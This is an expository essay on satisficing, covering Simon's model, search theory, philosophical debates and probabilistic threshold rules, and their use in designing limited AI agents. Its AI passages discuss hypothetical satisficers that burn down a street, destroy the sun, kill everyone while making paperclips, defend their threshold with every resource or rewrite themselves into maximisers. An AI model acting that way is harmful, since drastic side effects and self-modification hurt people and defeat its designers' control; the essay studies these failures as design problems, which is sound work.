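# Satisficing: why "good enough" is hard to specify formally

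## What "good enough" means and what a definition must supply

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An agent (a person, firm, animal or computer program) that chooses this way is called a satisficer. An agent that always seeks the best option is called a maximiser. The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s to explain how people and organisations make decisions with little time and incomplete information. Philosophers later adopted it as a view of what rationality or morality requires, and some artificial intelligence researchers adopted it in the hope that a machine designed to satisfice would not interfere with the rest of the world.

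Most people grasp the idea at once, but it is hard to state exactly. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, defended satisficing as a sensible strategy for much of ordinary life, though he admitted in a footnote that he knew of no precise way to characterise "good enough".

### Simon's house seller

The economic theory that Simon opposed assumes that the chooser knows every available action, its possible outcomes and how likely each one is, and can place all the outcomes on one scale of value. The chooser can then calculate which action is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a procedure that requires less computation. Giarlotta and Petralia, in *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024), count Simon's paper as the first formal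 model of choice by an agent with limited powers of reasoning.

The procedure begins with a cruder scale, which rates every outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In Simon's example, a house seller regards $15,000 (in 1955 prices) as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon himself raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 both pass, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. His first answer was that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Someone who sells at $16,000 then gives up only an unknown chance of a better offer. Simon also thought the two-valued scale was a fair approximation when extra money quickly loses its value to the seller.

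The other part of the procedure is search. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) identify search and the "aspiration level" as the two characteristic elements of Simon's model. The aspiration level is Simon's name for the threshold an option must reach to count as good enough. In his model, it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. The agent examines options in sequence and takes the first one that reaches the threshold. Suppose the offers for the house would be, in order, $13,000, $14,500, $16,000, $25,000 and $18,000. The seller refuses the first two, accepts $16,000 and never receives the $25,000 offer.

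This saves a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two middle-game positions in chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. He looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations. The agent can also avoid some awkward comparisons. A person weighing two jobs can set one minimum for salary and another for climate, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

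Simon's 1955 paper does not use the word "satisfice", which he introduced a year later in a paper about an organism that has to find food where food is rare. The organism cannot see far, and *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a later computer version, shows how much its success depends on its range of vision and on moving fairly directly. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) said the theory was important because it showed how a choice could be made with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information. His satisficer stops because searching takes effort, and nothing in the account suggests that it stops because getting more would do harm. Much of the later trouble with the concept comes from expecting it to cover both reasons for stopping.

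### Scores, utilities and averages

Scores and utilities are easy to confuse. A score is any measure of success, such as the price of the house. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome that, in standard theory, represents all of the agent's preferences, so a higher number always means a preferred outcome. Even in a simple sale, a higher price can
 come with a lower utility for the seller.

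Say the seller has a firm offer of $16,000. She could refuse it and wait for a richer buyer, who will turn up with probability one half and pay $25,000. If that buyer never appears, the house will fetch $12,000. She needs about $16,000 for her next home and has only modest plans for anything beyond that, so her utilities are 0 for $12,000, 60 for $16,000 and 100 for $25,000. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

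- accepting the offer: 1 × 60 = 60
- waiting: ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50

A maximiser always picks an option with the highest expected utility, so a maximising seller accepts the offer. If she maximised the average price instead, she would wait, because waiting brings in $18,500 on average.

Simon's seller needs less information to decide. Byron explains in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that the 1955 rule is to look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which removes probabilities from the choice. If the threshold is $15,000, accepting the $16,000 offer is certain to satisfy and waiting might bring only $12,000, so the seller accepts. The maximiser also accepts in this case. If the chance of the richer buyer rises to nine in ten, the expected utility of waiting rises to 90 and the maximiser waits. Simon's seller still takes the $16,000, because the rule doesn't take that chance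 into account.

### What people expect of a satisficer

By the time the idea reached discussions of AI, it had gained some extra meaning. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, a short post on ideas for controlling AI systems, Stuart Armstrong (2015) wrote that many people picture a satisficer as an agent that makes the minimum effort needed to reach its goal, disturbs the outside world no more than it has to, and is content to fail if success would require a great disturbance. He distinguished this informal notion from the standard one, in which a satisficer is simply an agent with a utility u and a threshold t.

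In its simplest form, the standard rule accepts any option x for which u(x) ≥ t. Suppose u is the sale price of a house and t is $15,000. One seller places an advertisement and gets $16,000. Another spends a year rebuilding the kitchen and gets the same price. A third also gets $16,000, after burning down the other houses for sale in the street so that buyers have no alternative. All three plans belong to the satisfactory set, meaning the set of available options that meet the threshold. The rule gives no reason to prefer the advertisement, because the inequality has no term for effort or damage.

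The bare rule also omits contentment with failure, and this omission has worse consequences. Suppose the market is so poor that only arson would raise the price to $15,000. The kind of agent people imagine would keep the house. Under the bare rule, however, arson is the only satisfactory option, so a seller who follows the rule strictly must commit it.

Defining u as the seller's utility instead of the price would exclude the arson, because any decent seller would assign a burnt street a very low utility. But u would then have to count everything of importance, and a designer who could write down such a number for a machine would have much less need of a satisficer. The rule would also still leave out the idea of minimum effort. If the threshold is 50, plans with utilities of 60 and 90 both pass, and the plan with 60 may well take more work.

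Some moral philosophers, Byron reports, see satisficing as an expression of the virtue of moderation, as when someone takes one slice of chocolate cake though three are on offer. Schmidtz rejects the connection because moderation concerns how much a person wants, while satisficing concerns how they go about getting it. Someone determined to be a millionaire by thirty can satisfice by stopping once they have the million, even though that goal is not moderate.

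The hope that minimum effort will limit damage assumes that disturbing the world takes work, as one reader noted in a comment beneath *Defining a limited satisficer*. If it does not, a satisficer asked for ten paperclips has two nearly equal plans, making ten paperclips and making ten paperclips while killing everyone, and it may choose whichever it finds first.

Armstrong responded by listing how a satisficer of the intended kind would behave. Its existence would make little difference to what agents with other goals could expect to achieve. It would not cause large changes for small gains, or even effectively resist an agent trying to lower the utility it was meant to secure. Another commenter objected that an agent with a fixed threshold would do the opposite, idling while the threshold was safe and using everything it had to defend the threshold once someone threatened it. Armstrong agreed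 that this was the behaviour to avoid, and said he was following the intuition about satisficers more than the formal definition. His list describes the desired behaviour but does not specify a rule that would produce it.

### Adding the order of search

The first comment on the post, by a reader who goes by the name Vaniver, went back to something Simon had and the bare inequality lacks. On Vaniver's account, a well-specified satisficer has

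- a function u(x), which gives the desirability of any solution x;
- a threshold u₀;
- a proposal sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the order in which the agent considers solutions.

The agent works through the sequence and stops at the first solution for which u(x) ≥ u₀. Anyone given all three items can work out exactly which solution it will choose, but the first two alone are usually not enough.

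Vaniver illustrated the sequence with the lighting of a room. To fill in the details, suppose the room is too bright, u rates from 0 to 10 how thoroughly an option cuts the glare, and u₀ is 7.

| Option | u | Place when the least effort and harm come first | Place when the highest u comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the ceiling lamp | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Half-close the curtains | 7 | 2 | 4 |
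| Put tinted film on the window | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Launch a satellite to block the sun | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Send a mission to destroy the sun | 10 | 5 | 1 |

In the first order, the agent tries the lamp, finds that 3 is too low, moves on to the curtains and stops. In the second, it starts with the mission to destroy the sun, finds that 10 is at least 7, and stops. Both runs use the same function and threshold. The second order is reasonable, since a good search often looks at the most promising candidates first.

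Economists know this sensitivity to order well. Their usual models have people choose from a set, which has no order, but *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) replaces the set with a list. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016), which models shoppers choosing among products on a shelf, notes that the order of the list can change a satisficing choice but not an ordinary rational one. The lower the threshold, the more the order matters. If every option is satisfactory, the chooser always takes the first, as *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) points out. Simon had seen the difficulty too. When a house is for sale, the order of the offers depends on when buyers arrive. A chess player with several forced mates available will play the first one found, and Simon admitted that no theory predicted which that would be. A computer program searching through plans is in the same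 position as the chess player.

Vaniver proposed choosing the order deliberately. A "well-behaved" satisficer considers solutions in ascending order of n(x), a measure of effort and harmful side effects, so that the curtains come very early and the sun so late that the agent will almost certainly never get there. This recovers much of the intuitive picture, but somebody has to supply n, and a measure of harmful side effects is not obviously easier to write down than a complete utility function. Vaniver also noted that a strictly well-behaved satisficer is solving an optimisation problem, since it finds the solution with the smallest n among those that reach the threshold. To keep the easy search that made satisficing attractive, Vaniver suggested settling for a sequence in which effort generally increases, though the agent may then occasionally consider something drastic too early.

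Even a perfect order does not make the agent accept failure. If the curtains jam and the shop has no tinted film, the next item on the list is the satellite. Formal models differ over what happens when no option qualifies. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024), a satisficer who finds no satisfactory option takes the last one on the list. If the threshold for the bright room were raised to 11 and the careful order kept, this agent would destroy the sun. The satisficer of *Decisions over Sequences* looks at a fixed number of options, k, and takes the best of those if none is satisfactory. With k set at three, it would put film on the window, which is harmless only because the list happened to start with harmless options. Neither agent can do nothing unless somebody has put "do nothing" in the right place on the list.

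A usable definition of a satisficer therefore has to specify what the agent scores (only the price of the house, for example, or everything the seller cares about), where the threshold lies, which option the agent takes when several reach it, and what keeps the rule in force after the first choice. Vaniver's function, threshold and sequence have a place for the first three answers but not the fourth. Without the fourth, a seller who would be content with $15,000 can still hand the sale to another agent and tell them to get the highest price possible.

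## Whether satisficing differs from maximising

Working out these details would be wasted effort if satisficing were the same as maximising. One argument that they are the same relies on the meaning of "utility". Utility already represents all of an agent's preferences, so an agent that turns down extra utility because it has enough is turning down an outcome it prefers.

The house seller from the earlier example assigns a utility of 60 to $16,000 and 100 to $25,000, and her threshold is 50. If two buyers offer those sums at the same time, both offers pass, so she may take the $16,000. If she has a motive for doing so, such as liking the family that wants to move in, her utilities should have reflected it by giving the smaller offer the higher number. If she has no such motive, she prefers the $25,000, and it is hard to see why she would refuse it.

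### Two meanings of utility

One reply is to apply the threshold to a score instead. A seller can want $15,000 for a house and not care about getting more, because price is only one of the things that matter to her. Her utility then rises with the price up to $15,000 and stays level above that. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes her a maximiser of this capped utility.

Another reply keeps satisficing distinct from maximising by treating utility as a record of what the agent would ideally prefer, which the agent need not act on. Economists who infer utilities from choices will not accept this, since for them a seller who regularly took $16,000 over $25,000 would have a higher utility for $16,000. The reply therefore needs another source for the utilities. For a machine, the obvious source is the programmer, who can write down a function u and separately instruct the program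 to stop once u reaches 50.

Both replies came up in the comments on an earlier post by Armstrong, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), which argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would tend to become a maximiser. One commenter thought Armstrong got this result by leaving contentment out of the utility function. The commenter argued that an agent will treat anything outside that function as an imposition and ignore it if it can. They compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and is subject to the law, but can exempt himself whenever he likes. The commenter proposed a utility that rises with the expected number of paperclips up to nine and then stays at nine, so that the agent gains nothing by becoming a maximiser.

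Armstrong answered that a satisficer is by definition content with a certain outcome even though it might prefer a better one, and that he was using "utility" to mean the satisficer's "ideal preferences". He said the commenter's agent was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He then observed that the debate had become "linguistic", because both of them accepted that his kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser and that the commenter's kind already is one. The commenter agreed.

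The disagreement was only about what the word means, but a designer still has to choose between two different designs. Armstrong's satisficer can settle for less expected utility than it could have had, so it could do better by its own measure if it changed its rule. The commenter's satisficer couldn't gain this way, but someone has to build the stopping point into its utility function correctly.

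### When further search is not worth its price

Another way to treat satisficing as maximising is to take into account the time and effort needed to find better options. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) starts from the fact that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, for example, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. A buyer who wants the lowest price has to ask around, and that takes time.

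In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who consults one seller pays $2.50 on average. A second inquiry lowers that average by 25 cents, a third by another 12.5 cents and a fourth by another 6.25 cents. Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of another inquiry equals the expected saving. If an inquiry takes 10 cents' worth of time, the buyer should consult three sellers. One time in eight, all three will ask $3, and the buyer will pay it although cheaper sellers remain. The buyer is still following a rule that minimises the expected total cost, even though stopping there can look like settling for good enough.

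Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many sellers to consult. Someone who can decide after each quotation whether to continue does better with a threshold, and Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out what the threshold should be. Weitzman's searcher, Pandora, has a number of closed boxes in front of her. Box i contains an unknown reward xᵢ and costs cᵢ to open. She may stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. When opening a box takes no time, its reservation price is the number zᵢ for which

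cᵢ = E[max(xᵢ − zᵢ, 0)]

where E is the average over the rewards the box might contain. The right-hand side is the improvement that opening the box would bring, on average, to someone who already holds a reward of zᵢ. At the reservation price, the improvement exactly pays for the opening. Pandora does best by always opening the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stopping as soon as her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

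For a house seller, each new buyer is a box. Suppose it costs $2,000 in advertising and upkeep to find a buyer, who is equally likely to offer $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000. Suppose also that there is no limit on the number of buyers and that the seller wants as much money as possible after costs. Try z = $15,000. An offer of $12,000 would add nothing to that, one of $16,000 would add $1,000, and one of $20,000 would add $5,000:

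(0 + 1,000 + 5,000) / 3 = 2,000

The seller's reservation price is $15,000, because at that price the expected gain from meeting one more buyer equals the cost of finding one. She refuses $12,000 and accepts either of the higher offers. On average she meets 1.5 buyers, which costs her $3,000, and sells for $18,000. That leaves her $15,000 after costs, the same as her reservation price. An offer is good enough for her when it is worth at least as much as continuing to search.

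This seller maximises, yet she accepts and refuses the same offers as Simon's seller with his threshold of $15,000. The two behave differently when the costs change. If finding a buyer cost only $1,000, the equation would give a reservation price of $17,000, and the maximiser would hold out for $20,000. Simon's seller would go on accepting $16,000 until experience of the market raised his aspiration level.

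Weitzman's rule also determines the order of search. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. But the department should try omega first, because the search ends if omega succeeds, and the department can still develop alpha if it fails. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. A search that maximises a score after costs will therefore often start with options that are unlikely to succeed but have a high value if they do, whereas Vaniver wanted a satisficer to start with whatever took least effort and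 did least harm.

### What the satisficer does not need to know

Schmidtz accepts that a satisficer and a cost-conscious maximiser may stop searching at the same point, but he argues that they still differ in why they stop and what they need to know. The satisficer stops because the best option so far is good enough, while the maximiser stops because she believes the expected gain from searching further no longer covers the cost. In the example of selling a house, the maximiser has to know the possible offers, their probabilities and the cost of finding another buyer, whereas the satisficer only has to know that he would accept $15,000.

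A defender of the reduction could say that the satisficer has made the same calculation without noticing. Schmidtz replies that people often lack the information for it, and that getting it may not be worthwhile. A shopper could look for the exact point at which comparing brands of toothpaste stops being worth the trouble, but this second search also takes time and effort. If the shopper is content to find roughly the right point, they are satisficing in the second search.

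Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, found a similar difficulty for computer programs that look for the shortest path to a goal. They count the time spent finding a solution as part of its quality, so a general in a hurry may be right to prefer a colonel who can draw up a somewhat risky battle plan in three hours to one who needs three days for a brilliant and safe one. But a program that checks whether its solution is the best, with time included, makes the solution worse by spending time on the check. Hansson and Mayer conclude that no program can guarantee the best solution when time counts. They think a program should still choose whatever seems to have the highest expected utility, so it tries to maximise but cannot prove that it has succeeded.

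Schmidtz's account also explains when a threshold is useful. People who know exactly what they want should stop when they find it, while people who don't are usually better off setting a time limit and taking the option they like best when it runs out. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that before looking for a house, he listed the features he wanted and decided to buy the first house that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had 85 per cent, and he bought it.

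Even so, Schmidtz treats satisficing only as a means to maximising. He thinks it is rational to satisfice about toothpaste or houses because this leaves time for other things and helps a person's life as a whole go as well as possible. He adds that there may be no best life to aim at when a person's deepest commitments conflict, so maximising over a whole life may not have a definite answer either.

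### A ranking that fits the choices

Economists have often set aside how people make choices, because for many purposes it is enough that people choose as if they were maximising something. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, shows that satisficing meets this condition if the agent always searches in the same order and takes the last option when none is satisfactory.

Rubinstein describes an employer who goes through job candidates alphabetically and hires the first whose test grade is high enough. Suppose the candidates are Adams, Baker, Clark and Davis (a, b, c and d), with grades of 55, 70, 40 and 90, and the pass mark is 60. Only b and d are satisfactory.

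| Candidates available | Satisfactory | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | b, d | b |
| a, c, d | d | d |
| a, c | none | c, as the last in order |

An employer who ranked the four candidates b, d, c, a and hired the highest-ranked one on any list would make the same choices as the satisficer. In general, such a ranking puts the satisfactory options first, in search order, then the others in reverse search order.

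This works because the procedure meets a consistency condition. If the agent chooses x from a menu, it must also choose x from any smaller menu that contains x. Rubinstein proves that choices meet this condition exactly when some ranking fits them all. The ranking places x above y if the agent chooses x when only those two are available. If x ranks above y and y above z, the agent must choose x from all three, because choosing y would conflict with its choice between x and y, and choosing z with its choice between y and z. By the consistency condition, x then ranks above z, so the ranking has no cycles. The satisficer meets the condition because removing options other than the chosen one leaves the rest in the same order. The first satisfactory option is still the first and, if none was satisfactory, the last option is still the last.

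However, it is strange to call this ranking the employer's preferences. It puts Baker, who scored 70, above Davis, who scored 90, only because Baker comes first in the alphabet. It puts Clark, who scored 40, above Adams, who scored 55, only because the employer has to hire someone when she reaches the end of the list. Anyone who inferred her opinions from her choices would conclude that she thought less of Davis than of Baker.

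The result also depends on the order of search being fixed. Suppose the employer reads a short list from the beginning but a long one from the end. With all four candidates available, she starts with Davis, finds a grade of 90 and hires him. With only Baker and Davis available, she starts with Baker and hires him instead. A ranking that fits the first choice must put Davis above everyone else, and one that fits the second must put Baker above Davis. No ranking does both, although in each case she hires the first satisfactory candidate she comes to.

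In local elections in California, candidates listed first on the ballot win more often than they would if order had no effect, according to research cited by Salant in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*. Salant treats a chooser as an automaton, a simple machine that moves between internal states as it processes options, and measures the complexity of a choice rule by the number of states it needs. He proves that any rule simpler than utility maximisation is sensitive to how the options are presented, and that the best compromise between high utility and low complexity is a form of satisficing that depends on what the chooser has already seen.

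Salant's theorem, like the theory of search costs, derives satisficing from maximising something broader. Simon himself used a model of costly search to explain where the aspiration level comes from. Rubinstein finds such projects interesting but does not see why anyone must follow them. A theorist can take a person's aspiration level as given, just as standard theory does with tastes. Rubinstein also warns that a threshold shown to be rational in one model may not be rational in another.

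### Knowingly taking less

Search costs and missing information explain why someone might stop before finding the best option. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), the philosopher Michael Slote went further, arguing that it can be rational to take less even when nothing prevents someone from getting more. As Schmidtz reports the view, a seller may accept a good offer immediately although she could wait a few days for a higher one at no cost or risk. She may simply be modest in what she wants, rather than anxious about losing the buyer or averse to dealing with money.

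Philip Pettit made the main objection in 1984, in response to an earlier statement of Slote's view. He argued that taking the worse option needs a reason, and whatever makes the other option better is already a reason to take that one. Schmidtz makes the same point with the example of a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. She cannot justify taking $200,000 by saying it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too.

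Slote answered that rational people do not need a reason for every choice. A woman may take a blouse out of the closet without being able to explain why she chose it over similar ones. Schmidtz agrees that she is not irrational. If she is late for a train, she does well to choose on impulse. But the seller would be taking one of her two offers after comparing them and seeing that the other was clearly better, and the woman did not choose her blouse that way.

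Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, thinks that the two sides have partly been arguing about different things. To rule out ignorance, Tucker considers only agents who know all their options and how they rank. Some of these agents aim at the best but give up part of it for the sake of something else. They may decline to produce the greatest total benefit because doing so would violate someone's rights, or because they put their own family first. Others aim at enough for its own sake and stop there, with no competing consideration. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for this second group and finds that supposed defenders of satisficing nearly always defend the first group instead. Even Slote's moderate person has a standing reason to take the best, which she weighs against the fact that she does not need any more.

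Tucker nevertheless defends satisficing in the stricter sense against Pettit's objection, which needs two premises:

- a better option always gives the agent some reason to choose it;
- an agent with such a reason may choose otherwise only if a competing consideration supports doing so.

Tucker accepts the first and rejects the second. Some reasons make it wrong to choose otherwise unless something outweighs them. The pain of an operation is such a reason to refuse it, though the need to save the patient's life outweighs it. Other reasons may make a choice acceptable without making it required. Tucker suggests that a gain in well-being is a demanding reason for someone who is not yet well off, and only a permissive one for someone who is. If the seller is already well off, the additional $10,000 gives her a good reason to accept the larger offer, but she makes no mistake if she accepts the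 smaller one.

This shows that Pettit's objection depends on an assumption a satisficer can deny, but not that merely permissive reasons exist. Readers who think one plainly ought to accept a free $10,000 still have no argument against their view. Tucker describes the result as a kind of stalemate, with no good argument yet on either side.

If Tucker's account is right, satisficing is coherent without appeal to search costs, and the agent's reasons really do change at the threshold. But the account permits taking either the smaller or the larger offer, so an agent that always took the best available option would never violate it.

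## Applying the threshold to outcomes, averages or probabilities

Most choices have uncertain results, and "good enough" can then mean several things. In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one reader compared a guaranteed 20 paperclips with a gamble that had a 90 per cent chance of producing an astronomical number and a 10 per cent chance of producing none. The reader thought a satisficer would definitely take the 20. Another commenter replied that it would be indifferent, because the gamble's average was above the threshold too. The first reader applied the threshold to the number of paperclips actually made, and the second applied it to the average.

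### Four rules

Let X be the number of paperclips an option will produce, which is uncertain when the agent chooses, and let t be the threshold. E[X] is the average of X, weighted by probability, and P(X ≥ t) is the probability that X reaches the threshold. There are at least four ways to turn "reach t" into a rule:

- The expectation threshold accepts any option for which E[X] ≥ t.
- Capped utility counts every result above t as if it were t, and chooses the option with the highest E[min(X, t)].
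- The success-probability rule chooses the option with the highest P(X ≥ t).
- The confidence rule accepts any option for which P(X ≥ t) ≥ c, where c is some level below 1.

Suppose t is nine paperclips, c is 0.85, and the agent has four options:

- A produces 9 for certain.
- B produces 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and otherwise none.
- C produces 20 with probability 0.9, and otherwise none.
- D produces 8 for certain.

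| Option | Expectation threshold: E[X] | Capped utility: E[min(X, 9)] | Success-probability rule: P(X ≥ 9) | Confidence rule, c = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, accepted | 9, chosen | 1, chosen | accepted |
| B | 10, accepted | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | rejected |
| C | 18, accepted | 8.1 | 0.9 | accepted |
| D | 8, rejected | 8 | 0 | rejected |

Option B comes from another comment on the same post. An agent that takes it will almost certainly make nothing, but it has applied the expectation threshold correctly, because a large enough prize makes up for any low probability. The commenter thought it more intuitive to cap the number of paperclips in each outcome before averaging. A satisficer that does this rejects the gamble and simply makes nine paperclips.

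The rules differ more if A and C are unavailable. The expectation threshold then accepts only B, so an agent that follows it strictly must take the gamble. Capped utility favours D, since eight paperclips are worth nearly as much as nine under that rule. The success-probability rule also selects B, because it gives no credit for a near miss and a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success is better than none. The confidence rule accepts neither option, so the agent needs a further instruction for that case.

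Simon's original rule accepts an action only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, so it accepts only A. It is close to the confidence rule with c set to 1. In practice, almost any action has some chance of going wrong, so a rule this strict would often accept nothing.

The two probability rules can be written as rules about averages. If each outcome scores 1 when it reaches the threshold and 0 when it does not, an option's average score is its probability of success. Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses such a score for an AI system asked to paint one car pink. A system that maximises the average ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with 0.999, so it has a reason to go to great lengths for tiny improvements. What the page calls a "less naive" satisficer follows the confidence rule instead and may carry out any plan that scores at least 0.95 on average. *Non-maximizing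 policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) applies the same translation to several events at once. A designer can set a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one, and express these requirements as limits on average scores.

Capped utility can also be read as a probability. Matheson points out that a utility scaled from 0 to 1 has the same mathematical properties as a cumulative probability. Suppose the agent does not know how many paperclips its owner needs, and considers every figure between zero and nine equally likely. Eight paperclips will then be enough with probability 8/9, and option C will be enough with probability 0.9. These are the capped utilities in the table, 8 and 8.1, divided by nine. Maximising capped utility is therefore the same as maximising the chance of reaching a target of unknown size, which is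 why the rule gives credit for near misses.

### The independence axiom

Two of the four rules maximise an average and two accept any option that passes a test, a difference that matters in expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences between lotteries (options with known probabilities) satisfy four axioms, the agent ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The converse also holds (Alaoui and Penta, 2022, *Attitudes towards success and failure*), so an agent that breaks one of the axioms is not maximising the expected value of any utility function.

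One of the axioms is independence. Take lotteries p, q and r and a probability α greater than zero. The axiom requires that p be at least as good as q exactly when

αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

Mixing the same chance of the same third lottery into both sides should not change which side is better.

An agent that treats all options averaging more than nine paperclips as equally good violates the independence axiom. Suppose option p gives 10 paperclips for certain and option q gives 20. Both pass the threshold, so the agent is indifferent between them. If each is mixed half and half with option r, which gives none, the averages fall to 5 and 10. Only the mixture with q passes, so the agent prefers it.

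Capped utility satisfies the axiom for the same options, since it values p and q at 9 each and the two mixtures at 4.5 each. So does the success-probability rule, which gives both options 1 and both mixtures ½. Each of these rules assigns a fixed number to every outcome and then averages, and any rule built that way satisfies the axiom. The confidence rule violates it. If the required probability of success is 0.85, plans with success probabilities of 0.9 and 1 both pass. But if each plan also depends on a machine that starts nine times in ten, the probabilities fall to 0.81 and 0.9, and only the second plan passes.

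This could matter if the mixture is a coin toss that comes before the choice. On tails the agent gets nothing, and on heads it gets either 10 paperclips or 20. Before the toss, only the plan to take 20 meets the threshold, so the agent would pay a small fee to reserve the 20. After heads, 10 and 20 are equally good, so if anyone asked, it would accept 10 in place of the 20 it had paid to reserve. Defenders of the axioms warn about this kind of exploitation in the standard argument that *On The Independence Axiom* sets out. One reader of Armstrong's post built a game-show example on the same gap between planning and acting.

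Armstrong's exchange with the commenter who wanted to build contentment into the utility function also depends on whether the cap applies to the average or to each outcome. The commenter's formula capped the average, as in min(E[X], 9), and another reader had used the same expression to describe Armstrong's own satisficer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a bounded maximiser, but this is true only if the cap applies to each outcome, as in E[min(X, 9)]. An agent using the commenter's formula as written accepts option B and violates independence.

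A defender of the expectation threshold could reject the axiom. *Expected utility without the independence axiom* calls it the most controversial of the four and describes the other three as very solid. There is also evidence that people often violate such axioms intentionally. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) asked subjects which axioms they endorsed and which gambles they preferred, then let them revise any answers that conflicted. Among the patterns with a clear interpretation, about 70 per cent of the violations were intentional. This weakens the claim that every violation is accidental, though people can intentionally keep a preference that leaves them open to exploitation.

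Another defence is that a threshold determines which options are permissible without making them equally good. An agent can rank 20 paperclips above 10 and still permit itself to take either. Its ranking then satisfies independence, and it has a reason to refuse the swap after the toss. But the rule does not require the agent to refuse, so it may still abandon the plan it needed to meet its threshold.

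### Maximising the chance of success

The probability versions go back to work in operations research, the mathematical study of planning. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) studied planning problems in which some of the data are random and a plan may break a constraint as long as the probability of doing so stays below a specified limit. They considered three objectives, which they named the E model (maximise the expected value), the V model (minimise the variance) and the P model (maximise a probability). They interpreted the P model so that they could compare Simon's satisficing with the more traditional objectives.

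Charnes and Kirby (1965) explain the reasoning behind the P model in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*. A person or firm regards some level k as satisfactory and wants the plan most likely to achieve it. Maximising the expected value might select a plan with a very high average but little chance of producing anything close to that average, while the P model might give up some of the average for a high chance of reaching k. Charnes and Kirby thought that people and firms often prefer the high chance of reaching k.

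A simple P model might take this form:

- maximise P(profit ≥ k)
- subject to P(steel used ≤ steel available) ≥ 0.95

The first line is the success-probability rule and the second is the confidence rule. A planner can therefore use both at once, maximizing the chance of profit while requiring only that the steel be very likely to last.

Charnes and Kirby also noticed that a P model will generally have many optimal plans, because raising the profit above k doesn't improve the objective. Some of these plans may earn more than others in every possible case, yet the model ranks them equally. In their proofs, Charnes and Kirby found the highest attainable probability of success, made it a constraint and then maximised a second objective, which they remarked could be anything they liked. That freedom is convenient for a mathematician looking for one optimal plan, but a designer who wants to know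 what a machine will do has to specify the second objective.

### A jump in utility at the target

Few people care only about whether they succeed. An investor who hopes to avoid a loss would still rather gain $1,000 than $10. In *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, Diecidue and van de Ven (2008) developed a model of someone who cares about both expected utility and the overall probabilities of success and failure. They proved that this model is equivalent to ordinary expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the aspiration level.

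Bakó and Neszveda (2024), in *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship*, use a simple version, in which the agent maximises

E[u(X)] − λP(X < t)

Here u is an ordinary utility function and λ is a fixed penalty for falling short. P(X < t) is the average of a score that is 1 for failure and 0 for success, so the penalty can move inside the utility function. Every outcome below the target t then loses λ in utility, and the graph of utility jumps up by λ at t.

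Let u be the number of paperclips in the earlier table, with t still at nine. Option A has no chance of failure and a value of 9. Option C has an average of 18 and fails one time in ten, so its value is 18 − 0.1λ. The two are equal at λ = 90, so the agent takes C if the penalty is 50, which makes C worth 13, and takes A if the penalty is 100, which makes C worth 8. As the penalty grows, the agent behaves more like one that follows the success-probability rule and uses average utility to break ties.

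The agent maximises an expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom. Special concern for reaching a target is therefore compatible with standard theory. But the agent is not a satisficer in the ordinary sense, because it still wants more once it is above the target.

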